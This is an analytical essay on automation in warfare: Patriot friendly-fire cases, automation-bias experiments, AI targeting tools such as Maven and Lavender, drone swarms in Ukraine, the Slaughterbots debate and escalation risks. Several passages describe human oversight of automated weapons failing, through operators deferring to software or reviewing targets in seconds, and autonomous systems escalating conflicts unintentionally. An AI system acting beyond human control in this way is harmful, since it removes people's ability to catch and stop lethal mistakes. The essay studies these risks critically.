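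American Patriot units made 11 engagements in the war. Nine were against ballistic missiles and two were against friendly aircraft, so 18 per cent of the engagements were mistakes. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and in 99.995 per cent of them no Patriot shot the aircraft down. Mistakes made up a large share of engagements but affected very few sorties because friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles.

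Suppose *F* friendly flights each have a chance *f* of being shot at, and *E* enemy missiles each have a chance *h*. The share of attacks that hit the wrong side is:

$$\frac{fF}{fF + hE} = \frac{2}{2 + 9} \approx 18\%$$

If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and the battery had engaged them all, the same two mistakes would have been about 0.2 per cent of the attacks. Whether the Patriot's error rate per friendly flight looks excellent or unacceptable could therefore depend on how many missiles the enemy fires.

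The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, similarly described the Patriot's operating protocol as largely automatic and suited to heavy missile attacks. But in Iraq there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, so crews had much more reason to doubt a missile symbol than the designers had assumed.

The board also explained that such errors are hard to avoid because, with some 60 batteries deployed, there were millions of possible sightings of friendly aircraft, so even a very unlikely failure could kill someone. To be 95 per cent sure that a system makes fewer than two errors per million sightings, testers would need about 1.5 million independent trials without an error. No army runs that many tests of firing at friendly aircraft, even in simulations with realistic surroundings.

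### Why the crews trusted the computer

Some of the faults were already known. The Defense Science Board noted that the encrypted IFF system had performed poorly in many training exercises before the war. According to Hawley, a series of operational tests had also shown that the Patriot's software could misclassify what it was tracking. Developers did not fully fix the problem in later software, and the crews' training never covered it.

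After the Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, its units adopted a culture of "trusting the system without question". Training consisted largely of routine drills, and the Army often put inexperienced soldiers in key positions. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that blamed twelve years of concentrating on ballistic missiles, during which officers lost some of the skills they needed to track everything in the air.

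Hawley writes that as engineers automated more of the system, its operators gradually became supervisors, but their training and procedures did not change to match. He therefore puts most of the responsibility on decisions made years earlier by designers, trainers and commanders. He recommended a clearer role for the operator and much more expert crews. The Defense Science Board wanted training to include confusing situations and surprises.

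In 1984, the sociologist Charles Perrow proposed a more pessimistic explanation for accidents of this kind, after studying the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. His "normal accident" theory concerns complex, tightly coupled systems like those in UNIDIR's warning. Perrow argued that serious accidents in such systems are rare but unavoidable, because small faults can combine in ways nobody foresaw and leave little time to intervene. Adding safety devices may not help, because each device makes the system more complex and can itself fail.

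The Tornado shootdown fits the theory well. The British inquiry named eight contributory factors, including the broad classification criteria, the missing codes, the aircraft's route and the crew's training. Most were minor on their own. The IFF is a safety device, but when it failed silently, the computer treated the lack of a signal as evidence of an enemy. The one-minute limit is an example of tight coupling.

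Other researchers reply that some organizations, such as aircraft carrier flight deck crews, run hazardous operations for years with very few accidents. Scharre acknowledges that good design and training lower the risk, but he agrees with Perrow that they cannot eliminate it. If they are right, it makes sense to limit how much one accident can destroy as well as how often accidents happen.

In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a friendly aircraft, a US Navy F/A-18, during operations against the Houthis in Yemen. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the shootdown to many problems, some of them systemic, while the crew was under stress from drone and missile attacks.

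### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Most experiments on it have used small American samples and have not involved weapons. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

Participants used the shape of a pictured aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds and part of the aircraft was hidden. In most test rounds they gave an answer, received a suggestion from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the suggestion was correct and whether they described its source as extensively tested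 or still under testing.

People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after its advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. A moderate background in AI apparently makes people more willing to defer to it than a minimal one.

However, changing an answer is not necessarily a mistake, because someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. Participants got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than a coin toss. The experiment is better evidence of who defers to a machine than of how often a trained operator would approve a wrong target.

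A follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), gave the same task to people closer to the job, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. It compared them with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. The comparison used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

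Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. Those percentages include trials in which the advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

This gives some support to the idea that training can reduce automation bias, but the cadets differed from the public in other ways too. They took the test in 2025, three years after the others, and got 77 per cent right in practice, against 52 per cent for the public, though practice scores had no significant effect in the model. The test also differed from combat in an important way, because participants identified the aircraft themselves before they saw the machine's suggestion, whereas the Patriot crew in Kuwait started from a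 symbol that already indicated a missile.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which they call algorithm aversion. This figure is probably too high, because it seems to include people who kept a correct answer that the AI had confirmed. They say they counted only advice that contradicted the participant's first answer, but the public sample has 1,592 trials, about as many as all the easier rounds with AI advice (702 people × 5 rounds × 45 per cent ≈ 1,580).

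The cadets also changed their answer more often when the researchers told them that the source of the advice had been extensively tested (8.5 per cent of trials) than when they were told that testing was still under way (4.6 per cent). Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and it is sensible behaviour if the assurance is true. But the Patriot crews had also received assurances about their system, and they had never received the test results that contradicted those assurances.

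People can become worse at catching a machine's errors as the machine becomes more reliable. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. Suppose engineers reduce *p* from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and the operators relax so much that *q* rises from 0.2 to 0.8. Wrong attacks then become 2.5 times rarer. Anyone who assumed that the operators would stay equally alert would expect wrong attacks to become ten times rarer, and would overestimate the system's safety by a factor of four.

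### AI-generated target lists and heavy bombs

A Patriot crew approves one shot at a time in response to a threat, but in a bombing campaign, software can now propose targets in bulk for people to approve. Kahn and colleagues write that the American Maven Smart System let about 20 people match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. US forces have used Maven extensively in the war against Iran, where they attacked thousands of targets in a short time.

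The best-known dispute concerns Gaza, where Israel has used the Gospel and Lavender systems to recommend targets and search databases of suspected combatants. In April 2024 +972 Magazine, citing unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender had marked, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

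Based on a later Washington Post investigation, Kahn and colleagues think the reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected how much certainty Israeli commanders demanded before an attack. Israel's use of software to help generate targets is well established, but how long people spent checking those targets is not.

A longer review would not guarantee that the process was safe. If commanders accept a moderate probability that a target is correct, an analyst who applies that standard conscientiously will still approve some wrong targets. Those errors are not caused by automation bias, because the analyst is following orders correctly. Kahn and colleagues make a similar point about any military whose procedures have people trust software more than its accuracy warrants.

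The payload determines how much harm each of those mistakes does. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, 50 of them are wrong, and reviewers catch half of the errors. The force then attacks 25 wrong targets. If it uses bombs with 900-kilogram charges, like the one in the earlier comparison of twelve small mistakes and one large one, those attacks cover as much area as about 45 of that comparison's fully autonomous drones, each firing all twelve of its missiles. These numbers are illustrative and do not describe Gaza. They also leave out bystanders near the 950 correct targets, who may be the larger group of victims when the bombs are heavy.

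In the damage-potential model, a semi-autonomous weapon is safer because people can stop after the first wrong attack. That works only if they find out the attack was wrong. A Patriot crew learns within hours that it has hit a friendly aircraft, but analysts who approve the bombing of a house may not learn for weeks, if ever, that the man inside was not a fighter. Until then they have no reason to stop, and the same flaw in the target list can cause one wrong attack after another even though a person approves each of them.

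### Whether people are better judges than machines

None of this shows that an unsupervised machine would do better, though some scholars think one eventually will. Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law in Copenhagen, argues in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that critics compare machines with an ideal soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and stays calm. Decades of psychological research show that real people fall far short of this, especially in danger. Heller lists cognitive and social biases, physical limits, and emotions such as stress and anger. He considers it inevitable that autonomous weapons will comply with the law of armed conflict better than soldiers do.

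Heller also rejects the idea that a machine "decides" to kill, because it applies targeting rules that people gave it, so the human decision comes earlier. He would replace the demand for "meaningful human control" with one for "meaningful human certification", so that people exercise their judgement mainly before the weapon is used.

The worst case of human error came in 1988, when the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian. The crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification and relied on their own mistaken judgement.

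Heller's evidence about people is strong, but it doesn't show how machines will perform. His solution also depends on the judgement of the people who certify the weapon. In the Patriot's case, people wrote the overly broad criteria and failed to act on the test results. Biases and institutional pressures affect engineers and officials too, though they have more than a minute to think.

Scharre argues for keeping a person involved, even if people make no fewer mistakes than software, because software follows its instructions even when they no longer suit the situation, whereas a person can notice that something makes no sense. A Soviet officer did so in 1983, when a warning system falsely reported American missiles. Unlike copies of one program, people also make different mistakes from one another.

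Suppose 60 batteries face the same confusing situation. If each crew independently has a 10 per cent chance of firing wrongly, about six will do so, and the chance that 20 or more will is less than one in a million. Now suppose 60 copies of one program make the decision, and the program has a 10 per cent chance of containing a flaw that this situation triggers. The average number of wrong attacks is still six, but there is a 10 per cent chance that all 60 batteries fire.

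Instead of leaving the decision to either a person or a machine, a military could require both to identify a target as hostile before an attack. Under such a rule the Vincennes crew could not have fired at an aircraft that the ship's system had identified as civilian. The Tornado would still have been lost, because the battery's crew accepted the computer's mistake, so the rule helps only when the person makes a separate judgement. The rule also causes more real threats to be missed. If the machine and the person each independently reject 5 per cent of real threats by mistake, nearly 10 per cent are not attacked. A bomber crew can usually accept that and look for another target, but a battery under missile attack may not survive it.

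## Small warheads in large numbers

Requiring an operator to approve each attack catches mistakes and also limits how many weapons a force can use at once, because each trained operator can direct only a few at a time. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and the physicists Anthony Aguirre and Max Tegmark argue that autonomous weapons remove this limit and would let a small group kill on an enormous scale with tiny explosive charges. They are mainly worried about deliberate killing, so their argument applies even to weapons that never malfunction.

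### The scalability argument

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. An ordinary weapon needs someone to use it. Russell (2016), in *Robots in war*, points out that a million Kalashnikov rifles can kill a great many people only if a million soldiers carry them, and those soldiers need more or less a whole nation-state to support them.
2. An autonomous weapon needs no operator during the attack, so a few people can launch a very large number.
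3. A tiny charge can kill if it explodes close enough to a person. Russell puts the amount at three grams in Issues in Science and Technology's *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*.
4. Factories could make such small weapons very cheaply. Russell imagines a million of them in one shipping container, though he calls this scenario speculative.
5. Money and production, rather than the number of soldiers, therefore limit how many people an attack can kill.

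In a January 2018 article with Ariel Conn, which *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018) quotes, Russell, Aguirre and Tegmark called scalability "an inescapable logical consequence of autonomy". Whether it is inescapable depends on how much of the operator's work the software takes over. The number of weapons a force can use at once is roughly:

$$N = \min\left(kP,\ \frac{B}{c}\right)$$

Here *P* is the number of operators, *k* is the number of weapons each can handle at once, *B* is the budget and *c* is the cost of one weapon. Suppose a group has 100 operators and enough money for 100,000 weapons. It can use 100 at once if each weapon needs its own operator, or 500 if each operator can handle five. Money becomes the limit only when each operator can handle 1,000 weapons, and in practice nobody would then be directing them individually.

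The formula covers only weapons in use at the same time, but over months of war the same operators can launch one drone after another. Small quadcopters now cause most battlefield casualties in Ukraine, according to The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, even though each can require up to six people to control and maintain it. So small warheads can kill on a large scale without autonomy, given enough people and time, but autonomy would allow a few people to do it quickly.

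By Russell's figures, this would also take little explosive. A million three-gram charges contain three tonnes of explosive, about as much as seven or eight 900-kilogram aircraft bombs. The Hiroshima bomb released 5,000 times as much energy. *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (Kallenborn, 2020), a study for a US Air Force research centre, gives its estimated death toll as between 90,000 and 146,000. If one in ten of Russell's million weapons killed someone, the toll would be similar. Most of a nuclear explosion's energy goes into air, ground and buildings, while a weapon that finds its own target can put a few grams of explosive where they are lethal.

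Some of the claims go too far. Russell writes that a million autonomous weapons would need no support personnel, but somebody still has to store, transport and launch them. *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons*, a page from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban, states that the harm depends "solely" on how many weapons the attacker has, but it also depends on how many get past the defences.

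The argument does expose a gap in the claim that autonomous weapons would spare civilians by identifying targets better than soldiers do. Russell replies that its proponents assume armies will use the new weapons on the same occasions and against the same targets as before, which is like assuming that armies would fire cruise missiles only where they once threw spears. Autonomous weapons could make each attack more accurate but also make far more attacks possible, including deliberate attacks on civilians.

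### Drone production and operators in Ukraine

Production is no longer much of an obstacle, at least for drones larger than the ones Russell imagines. In March 2025 Ukrainian officials said they planned to buy about 4.5 million first-person-view drones that year, after buying more than 1.5 million drones in 2024. Operators steer first-person-view drones using video from the drone's camera, and the planned purchase is large enough to make operators scarcer than drones.

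That shortage explains much of the interest in automation. Mukhina (2026) reports in *One pilot, five bombers* that Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian drone unit, has one operator run a raid by five bombers to save manpower. The table compares other arrangements, all from The Straits Times except the cargo flights, which are from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026).

| Arrangement | People and drones | What the software does | What a person does |
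|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary small drone | Up to six people for one drone | Varies | Pilots it and chooses the target |
| Pasika, from the firm Sine Engineering | One operator, several drones | Flies them to an area, where they circle | Identifies the targets and orders the strikes |
| Swarmer, first reported success in September 2025 | One operator, one scout and two bombers | Carries out the attack | Finds the target with the scout |
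| Cargo flights by the Da Vinci Wolves battalion, 2026 | One operator, a group of drones | Plans routes and flies without GPS | Takes manual control in the final minutes |

Swarmer says it has tested groups of up to 25 drones. The cargo battalion doubled its deliveries within a month, according to the ministry, which is promoting the technology. The documented ratios in combat are three to five drones per operator, which is a big change for an army short of pilots but far below a thousand.

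Large attacks with small drones have also relied on many pilots. When Ukraine attacked Russian air bases in June 2025, President Zelensky said the operation had used 117 drones and a corresponding number of operators.

"Autonomous drone" can refer to several functions. Automated navigation takes the aircraft to an area, and coordination software keeps drones in a group from colliding or all attacking the same object. Final guidance steers a drone into a target that a person has already picked, which helps when jamming cuts the radio link in the last seconds. None of these functions makes the drone an autonomous weapon, because a person still chooses the target. Swarmer's bombers attack automatically, but only after the operator has found a target. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, wants vast numbers of drones to find targets independently, but it counts target detection and identification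 among the challenges still ahead, according to Mediafax's *Schimbare istorică*, a Romanian report based on an article in The Economist.

Evidence from outside Ukraine is thinner. Israel used a drone swarm in Gaza in 2021 to track down groups firing rockets, but it is unclear how the drones communicated. According to a UN report that Russell cites, Turkish Kargu-2 drones "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating fighters in Libya in 2020. Russell considers this an autonomous attack, though "remotely engaged" could equally describe piloted drones.

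Russia's V2U attack drones have different wing colours for different target priorities. A drone that sees the one ahead miss takes over its target. But if it loses sight of that drone, it may attack out of turn and mislead the drones behind it. Zachary Kallenborn, who wrote the Air Force study, describes a larger version of this problem in the Future of Life Institute's *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms and the Riskiest Aspects* (2021). In a swarm of 10,000 drones that share information, one drone's mistake can spread to all of them. Aggregate damage potential can therefore be high even without a software flaw that every drone would have triggered on its own.

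### How long each decision takes

Better navigation lets an operator keep more drones in the air, but it does not shorten the time needed to choose a target. If an operator gives each attack *m* minutes of attention, *P* operators can direct at most this many attacks per hour:

$$A = \frac{60P}{m}$$

Suppose the 100 operators in the earlier example spend three minutes on each attack. They can direct 2,000 attacks an hour, so 100,000 weapons would take them 50 hours. If they spent only 20 seconds, the review time that some Israeli officers reported for the Lavender system, they would finish in under six hours. If operators didn't have to approve each attack, all the weapons could attack at once.

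A rule that a person must approve every target therefore limits the scale of an attack only if approval takes real time and attention.

Kallenborn doubts that people can properly supervise large numbers of drones. A security guard can watch 50 video feeds of empty hallways, he says, because nothing is happening in them. On a battlefield, the cameras are moving, people come and go, and the enemy is trying to hide. He thinks this creates a strong incentive to let the software choose targets. But an army could instead use fewer drones at once, or have operators approve a defined group of military vehicles rather than each vehicle separately.

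### The "Slaughterbots" dispute

In November 2017 Russell and the Future of Life Institute presented a short film, *Slaughterbots*, at the CCW talks in Geneva. In the film, a company demonstrates tiny quadcopters that find and kill selected people, and unknown attackers then use them against politicians and students. Many of Russell's colleagues thought the sales pitch was real. The Russian ambassador told him such weapons were 25 or 30 years away.

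Scharre replied within weeks in CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017). He called the film effective propaganda but said it failed as an argument for a ban. Mind Matters (2018) quotes the four assumptions he objected to: that governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defences exist, that governments cannot keep military-grade weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists can launch large coordinated attacks. He thought these ranged from questionable to "completely fanciful".

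Russell and his co-authors answered in January 2018 that small lethal drones were already in mass production, and gave as an example the American Switchblade, an anti-personnel weapon with a wingspan of 0.6 metres. Ukraine's purchases of millions of drones have since proved them right about production. But the Switchblade has an operator who watches its video and picks the target, so it was not evidence that anyone was mass-producing autonomous weapons.

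Scharre's argument about what governments want is the stronger one. In an interview for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Russell told Crowder (2017) that a wartime crash project could probably produce a miniaturized, mass-produced weapon in less than two years. Nearly nine years later, no government is known to have tried. A commenter on *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety*, an online forum post, had already concluded after three years that such weapons were "really not so easy or useful". The war in Ukraine suggests that their limited usefulness is a larger obstacle than the difficulty of making them. Armies want drones that can fly several kilometres and disable a vehicle, so they buy bigger ones.

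Still, a state can end up with most of the parts of a weapon of mass destruction without intending to build one. Ukraine is automating its drones because it is short of soldiers and Russia jams radio links. If its companies solve target identification, the same software could direct attacks on people in general.

Scharre was right that defences exist. Kallenborn lists guns, lasers, microwaves, jamming and nets, and cites a count of 537 counter-drone systems on the market. But that count is weak evidence of how well the systems work, and small drones cause most casualties in Ukraine despite years of jamming and the nets that both armies hang over supply roads.

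Automation also weakens some defences more than others. Jamming cuts a drone's link to a pilot or to GPS, so it is least effective against a drone that needs neither. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine says its cargo drones stay on course under jamming, although they rely on secure communications. Walls and nets work the same way whether a person or software steers the drone, and they work best against the smallest charges. Soldiers can prepare such protection more easily than civilians in a city can, so Scharre's point is stronger for battlefields than for the attacks in the film.

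The record so far also supports Scharre on terrorists. The Islamic State carried out more than 100 drone attacks in one month during the battle of Mosul, according to Kallenborn. In January 2018, 13 improvised drones attacked two Russian bases in Syria. Rebels claimed to have destroyed an expensive missile launcher, but Kallenborn found no independent confirmation, and the Russians claimed to have stopped every drone. These attacks were serious, but no non-state group is known to have come close to fielding the thousands of coordinated weapons that mass killing would require.

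Scharre added that simple versions of the technology were already within terrorists' reach, so he thought a ban looked futile. Russell distinguishes between one weapon and a hundred thousand. He told Breaking Defense (2019) that, according to colleagues, students could build a single assassination drone as a class project. Mass production needs factories and suppliers, which a treaty can affect. This is a good reply, but it is somewhat weaker now. Factories have begun to make millions of drones that lack only the software to choose targets, and keeping that software out of circulation is harder than inspecting a factory.

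### Swarms as weapons of mass destruction

Like Russell, Kallenborn wants to classify some drone swarms as weapons of mass destruction, but only those that are armed and fully autonomous. He defines a drone swarm as several unmanned vehicles that share an objective and change their behaviour by communicating with one another. If people coordinate all the drones, or program their movements in advance, he calls them "drones en masse". By "fully autonomous" he means that the drones move and choose targets by themselves, which could include a swarm that a supervisor can stop.

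If swarms are labelled weapons of mass destruction, the treaties that keep such weapons off the seabed and out of orbit would apply to them. The label could also affect decisions to go to war. In a 2012 poll that Kallenborn cites, 17 per cent of Americans favoured military involvement in Syria, but 63 per cent would have favoured it if the Syrian government used chemical weapons on its people. According to War on the Rocks' *In Defense of 'WMD'*, critics of the term say that before the 2003 invasion it made Iraq's supposed chemical and biological weapons seem as dangerous as nuclear ones.

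The researcher Seth Carus found 20 definitions of "weapon of mass destruction" within the US government alone. Some depend on the agent, usually nuclear, biological or chemical. Most of these exclude a swarm armed with explosives, however many people it kills, but include the ricin pellet that killed the Bulgarian dissident Georgi Markov. Other definitions depend on the casualties or destruction, so they include a large enough swarm but also the airliners used in the September 2001 attacks. A United Nations definition from the 1940s combines the two approaches by listing atomic, radioactive, chemical and biological weapons and adding future weapons "comparable in destructive effect". Kallenborn objects that a chemical weapon may kill only one person, so a handgun would be comparable. This reads the definition very literally, since its drafters plainly had large attacks in mind.

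None of these definitions depends on human control. Kallenborn introduces it by asking why governments treat weapons of mass destruction differently from other weapons, and he finds three reasons.

The first is the degree of harm. He argues that swarms qualify because users can add drones until they pass any threshold. In an article for the Modern War Institute, he points to Intel, which went from flying 100 drones at once in 2016 to 2,018 in 2018. But Intel's drones flew choreographed light shows, which are evidence that drones can coordinate their navigation but not that they can choose targets. Enough artillery would also pass any threshold, so scale sets swarms apart only if a few people can achieve it, which is also Russell's premise about operators.

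Kallenborn's second reason is moral. Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons are hard to confine to military targets, and he argues that autonomous swarms are too, because current software cannot reliably tell a rifle from a rake or recognize that a soldier is wounded. He accepts that the problem is smaller at sea and that better software might reduce it. The problem also gets worse when a weapon can move. He writes that a gun turret that chooses its own targets on the Antarctic ice threatens nobody, but one on wheels could wander into a research station.

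Russell seems to worry about the opposite, a swarm so selective that it could kill every male of a certain age in a city. Both fears can be justified, because separating lawful from unlawful targets requires an understanding of context that software lacks, but an attacker who wants to kill civilians does not need to make that distinction. Better target recognition would weaken Kallenborn's moral criterion while making the kind of attack Russell describes easier.

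The remaining reason is how a weapon causes harm. Poison, disease and radiation require special defences such as masks and vaccines, and can remain harmful long after an attack. Swarms do not meet this criterion because they use ordinary explosives and bullets. Kallenborn also considers them less lethal than traditional weapons of mass destruction.

He is therefore left with two of his three reasons, and the first depends on the size of the swarm. He concedes that a two-drone swarm attacking a military base in wartime probably should not prompt outside intervention, whereas 10,000 drones attacking civilians might. A definition that specified a number of weapons, or of people they could kill in one attack, would describe the danger better than one based on autonomy alone.

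### Where operators set the limit, and where payload does

For deliberate attacks on people in the open, human control matters much more than payload. In the example of 100 operators, removing individual control increases the number of weapons in use at once from 100 to 100,000 without changing the charge. An upper limit on payload would not prevent this, since a few grams are enough to kill a person. It might make matters worse by steering money towards smaller weapons, which are cheaper and therefore more numerous.

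In late 2019 Tegmark brought together supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons at his house in Boston, where the group considered a minimum payload, which would ban weapons below a certain weight and explosive charge. Russell writes in Issues in Science and Technology that such a ban could eliminate anti-personnel swarms while letting the major powers keep their autonomous submarines, tanks and aircraft. He would still prefer a total ban, because manufacturers would press for smaller weapons and a black market would probably appear.

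The minimum payload would have to be fairly high. The Kargu-2 carries about 1.4 kilograms of explosive, and many of the drones that Ukraine buys in bulk carry a similar amount, so a minimum of a few hundred grams would still allow the weapons that factories already produce in the greatest numbers. A high minimum would reduce the danger of mass killing by swarms, but it would make individual accidents worse, because each remaining weapon would do more harm if it attacked the wrong target.

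Payload limits what small drones can do against buildings, bridges or people behind thick walls. By the cube-root law, about 49,000 charges of 1.4 kilograms, spread out so that their blasts did not overlap, would match the Hiroshima bomb's blast area at any given peak pressure. They would not flatten a city, because the pressure from each would last less than a two-hundredth as long as the pressure from the bomb. Destroying buildings takes heavier charges, which need larger and more expensive drones, so the same budget buys fewer. Kallenborn also notes that ordinary anti-aircraft weapons are more effective against large drones.

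Swarms are also less certain to deliver what they carry. If defences stop 99 weapons in every 100, only 1,000 weapons from an attack of 100,000 get through, and the attacker may not know beforehand whether the defences will be that effective. Kallenborn therefore expects nuclear weapons to remain a more reliable deterrent, since a single warhead that gets through does immediate and massive damage.

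## Escalation and nuclear weapons

The damage-potential model counts only the harm that a weapon itself does, and it assumes that stopping the weapon after its first mistake reduces that harm. Either assumption can fail when nuclear-armed states confront each other. An autonomous drone with a small warhead could start a war by hitting one ship, and nearly all the deaths would then come from other weapons. A nuclear missile can destroy a city in its only attack, so there would be no further attacks to prevent.

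### An armed drone on patrol before a war

A Harpy cannot return to base, so whoever launches one has already decided to use force. A drone that can return can also patrol before any fighting has begun. If the drone is armed and fully autonomous, Scharre writes, its software may decide whether hostilities start as well as what to attack. He thinks governments may avoid such patrols in peacetime but finds them entirely plausible in a crisis. The drone puts no crew at risk, reacts quickly and can defend itself if the enemy jams its radio link.

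An autonomous drone can escalate a conflict even when it identifies its target correctly. It may find a real enemy radar, match it to its list of targets and destroy it while its government is still trying to avoid a war. Better target recognition would not help, because the missing information is political.

A simple sum shows why payload is a poor guide here. Let *H* be the number of people the attack kills directly, *e* the chance that it starts a war, and *W* the number that the war would kill. The expected number of deaths is:

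$$E = H + eW$$

Suppose the drone kills 10 sailors, the chance of war is 1 in 1,000, and the war would kill 100,000 people. The expected toll is 110, with 10 deaths from the attack and 100 from the possible war. Halving the warhead's deadliness reduces the toll only to 105, unless the smaller attack also makes war less likely. An officer who stops nine out of ten such attacks reduces the toll from 110 to 11. These numbers are invented, but the warhead has little effect on the expected toll whenever the expected deaths from war (*eW*) are much larger than the deaths from the attack itself (*H*).

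The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, expects senior American officials to limit autonomous weapons if China blockades Taiwan, because of the risk of escalation and because nobody can see how advanced AI models reach their decisions. But some of the rules that navies and air forces follow when they meet explicitly cover only crewed ships and aircraft, according to Breaking Defense. Tom Shugart, a retired American submarine commander, has drafted measures to fill this gap, ranging from a unilateral American statement to negotiations with China.

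### The flash-crash analogy

If both sides have autonomous weapons, each side's software may react to the other's. Scharre illustrates what can follow with the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10 per cent of its value within minutes. According to the official investigation, one firm's program completed a sale in 20 minutes that would normally have taken several hours, and high-speed trading programs then drove prices down further. Researchers have disputed this account. In 2015 the US Justice Department charged a London trader with manipulating the market by exploiting how such programs behave, and independent studies suggest that several causes combined.

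Competitors keep their algorithms secret because a rival who can predict an algorithm can also trick it, so nobody can test beforehand how two of them will interact. People were supervising the stock market during the 2010 flash crash, but trading algorithms did their damage before anyone could step in. Scharre calls the military equivalent a "flash war".

He also points out the main weakness in the comparison, which is that no regulator can halt a war. After the 2010 crash, regulators expanded the use of "circuit breakers", which halt trading when a price falls too fast, and on one day in August 2015 more than 1,000 of them tripped. Some mistakes in markets are also reversible, unlike the sinking of a ship. After that crash, prices recovered most of their losses the same afternoon, and the exchanges cancelled the most absurd trades.

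But combat is slower than automated trading. A drone has to fly to its target and has limited ammunition, and a skirmish between drones becomes a major war only if people send in more forces. The market crash is good evidence that rival programs can interact in ways neither designer foresaw, but weak evidence that leaders would have no time to stop a skirmish from escalating.

### Why autonomous weapons might make crises less stable

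The physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer apply similar reasoning to armed swarms in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017). In their scenario, two hostile swarms patrol close to each other, and either could destroy the other within seconds. A side that waits for human orders may lose its swarm before it can respond, so each side has a reason to program an immediate counter-attack. Once both have done so, a glint of sunlight that one swarm mistakes for a missile's flame, a sudden manoeuvre or a malfunction could start an exchange of fire that neither government wanted.

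The argument holds only if neither side is willing to be hit first. A government may be willing to lose a few hundred cheap, uncrewed drones to avoid a war, and if so, it can program its swarm to hold fire. Holding fire is much harder if the enemy swarm threatens something the government cannot do without, such as the radars and communications on which its nuclear forces depend.

In *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation*, published by the think tank RAND in 2020, RAND researcher Burgess Laird describes a scenario set around 2030 in which Russia has invaded a Baltic state. In a conventional campaign to expel the invaders, NATO sends swarms against air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad, Russia's territory on the Baltic coast. Some of these sites also serve Russia's nuclear forces, so leaders in Moscow may conclude that NATO is preparing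 to disarm Russia, and feel pressure to use nuclear weapons while they still can.

Human approval of each strike would not remove this danger, because the swarm is attacking what NATO wants it to attack. The risk comes from the type of target, so crewed aircraft with guided bombs could create it too, though autonomy makes attacks faster and larger. Laird also worries that autonomous weapons would be bad at reading signals. If one side slows its attacks to make room for talks, the other side's software, written to exploit every tactical opening, may treat the pause as a chance to advance.

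Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) argue that, over the longer term, replacing soldiers with machines makes it politically easier to start a fight. Well-matched rivals may then enter more small conflicts, any of which could widen. But some writers quoted by The Forge, an Australian military publication, consider such systems non-escalatory because they put fewer soldiers at risk. Both views can be true if clashes become more common but each one is less likely to escalate.

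### RAND's wargame

RAND tested some of these ideas in a wargame and published the results in 2020. Yuna Wong, who led the work, describes it in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). The game was set in a future where China dominated its region and the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to balance against it. All of them had AI and autonomous systems. The designers wanted to know whether a conflict could escalate at machine speed if machines made decisions at that speed.

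Players could choose how much autonomy to give their systems and, according to RAND's summary, used those settings to signal resolve. Giving up the power to back down is an old way to make a threat more believable. A government might therefore reduce human control on purpose, at the moment when a mistake would do the most harm.

The speed of the autonomous systems caused escalation that the players had not intended. The designers had wondered beforehand whether robots might destroy one another without anyone caring much. In the game, however, the fighting killed people, and "it was a different game after that", Wong says. The summary also suggests that crewed forces may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones, and that machines will probably be worse than people at interpreting signals, especially those meant to calm a crisis.

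RAND calls the study exploratory, and a single game cannot show that autonomy caused the escalation. No second game played out the same crisis with crewed ships and aircraft. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* lists problems common to wargames: designers run them only a few times and cannot control for the players' backgrounds or moods, and the format pushes players towards action more than real life does.

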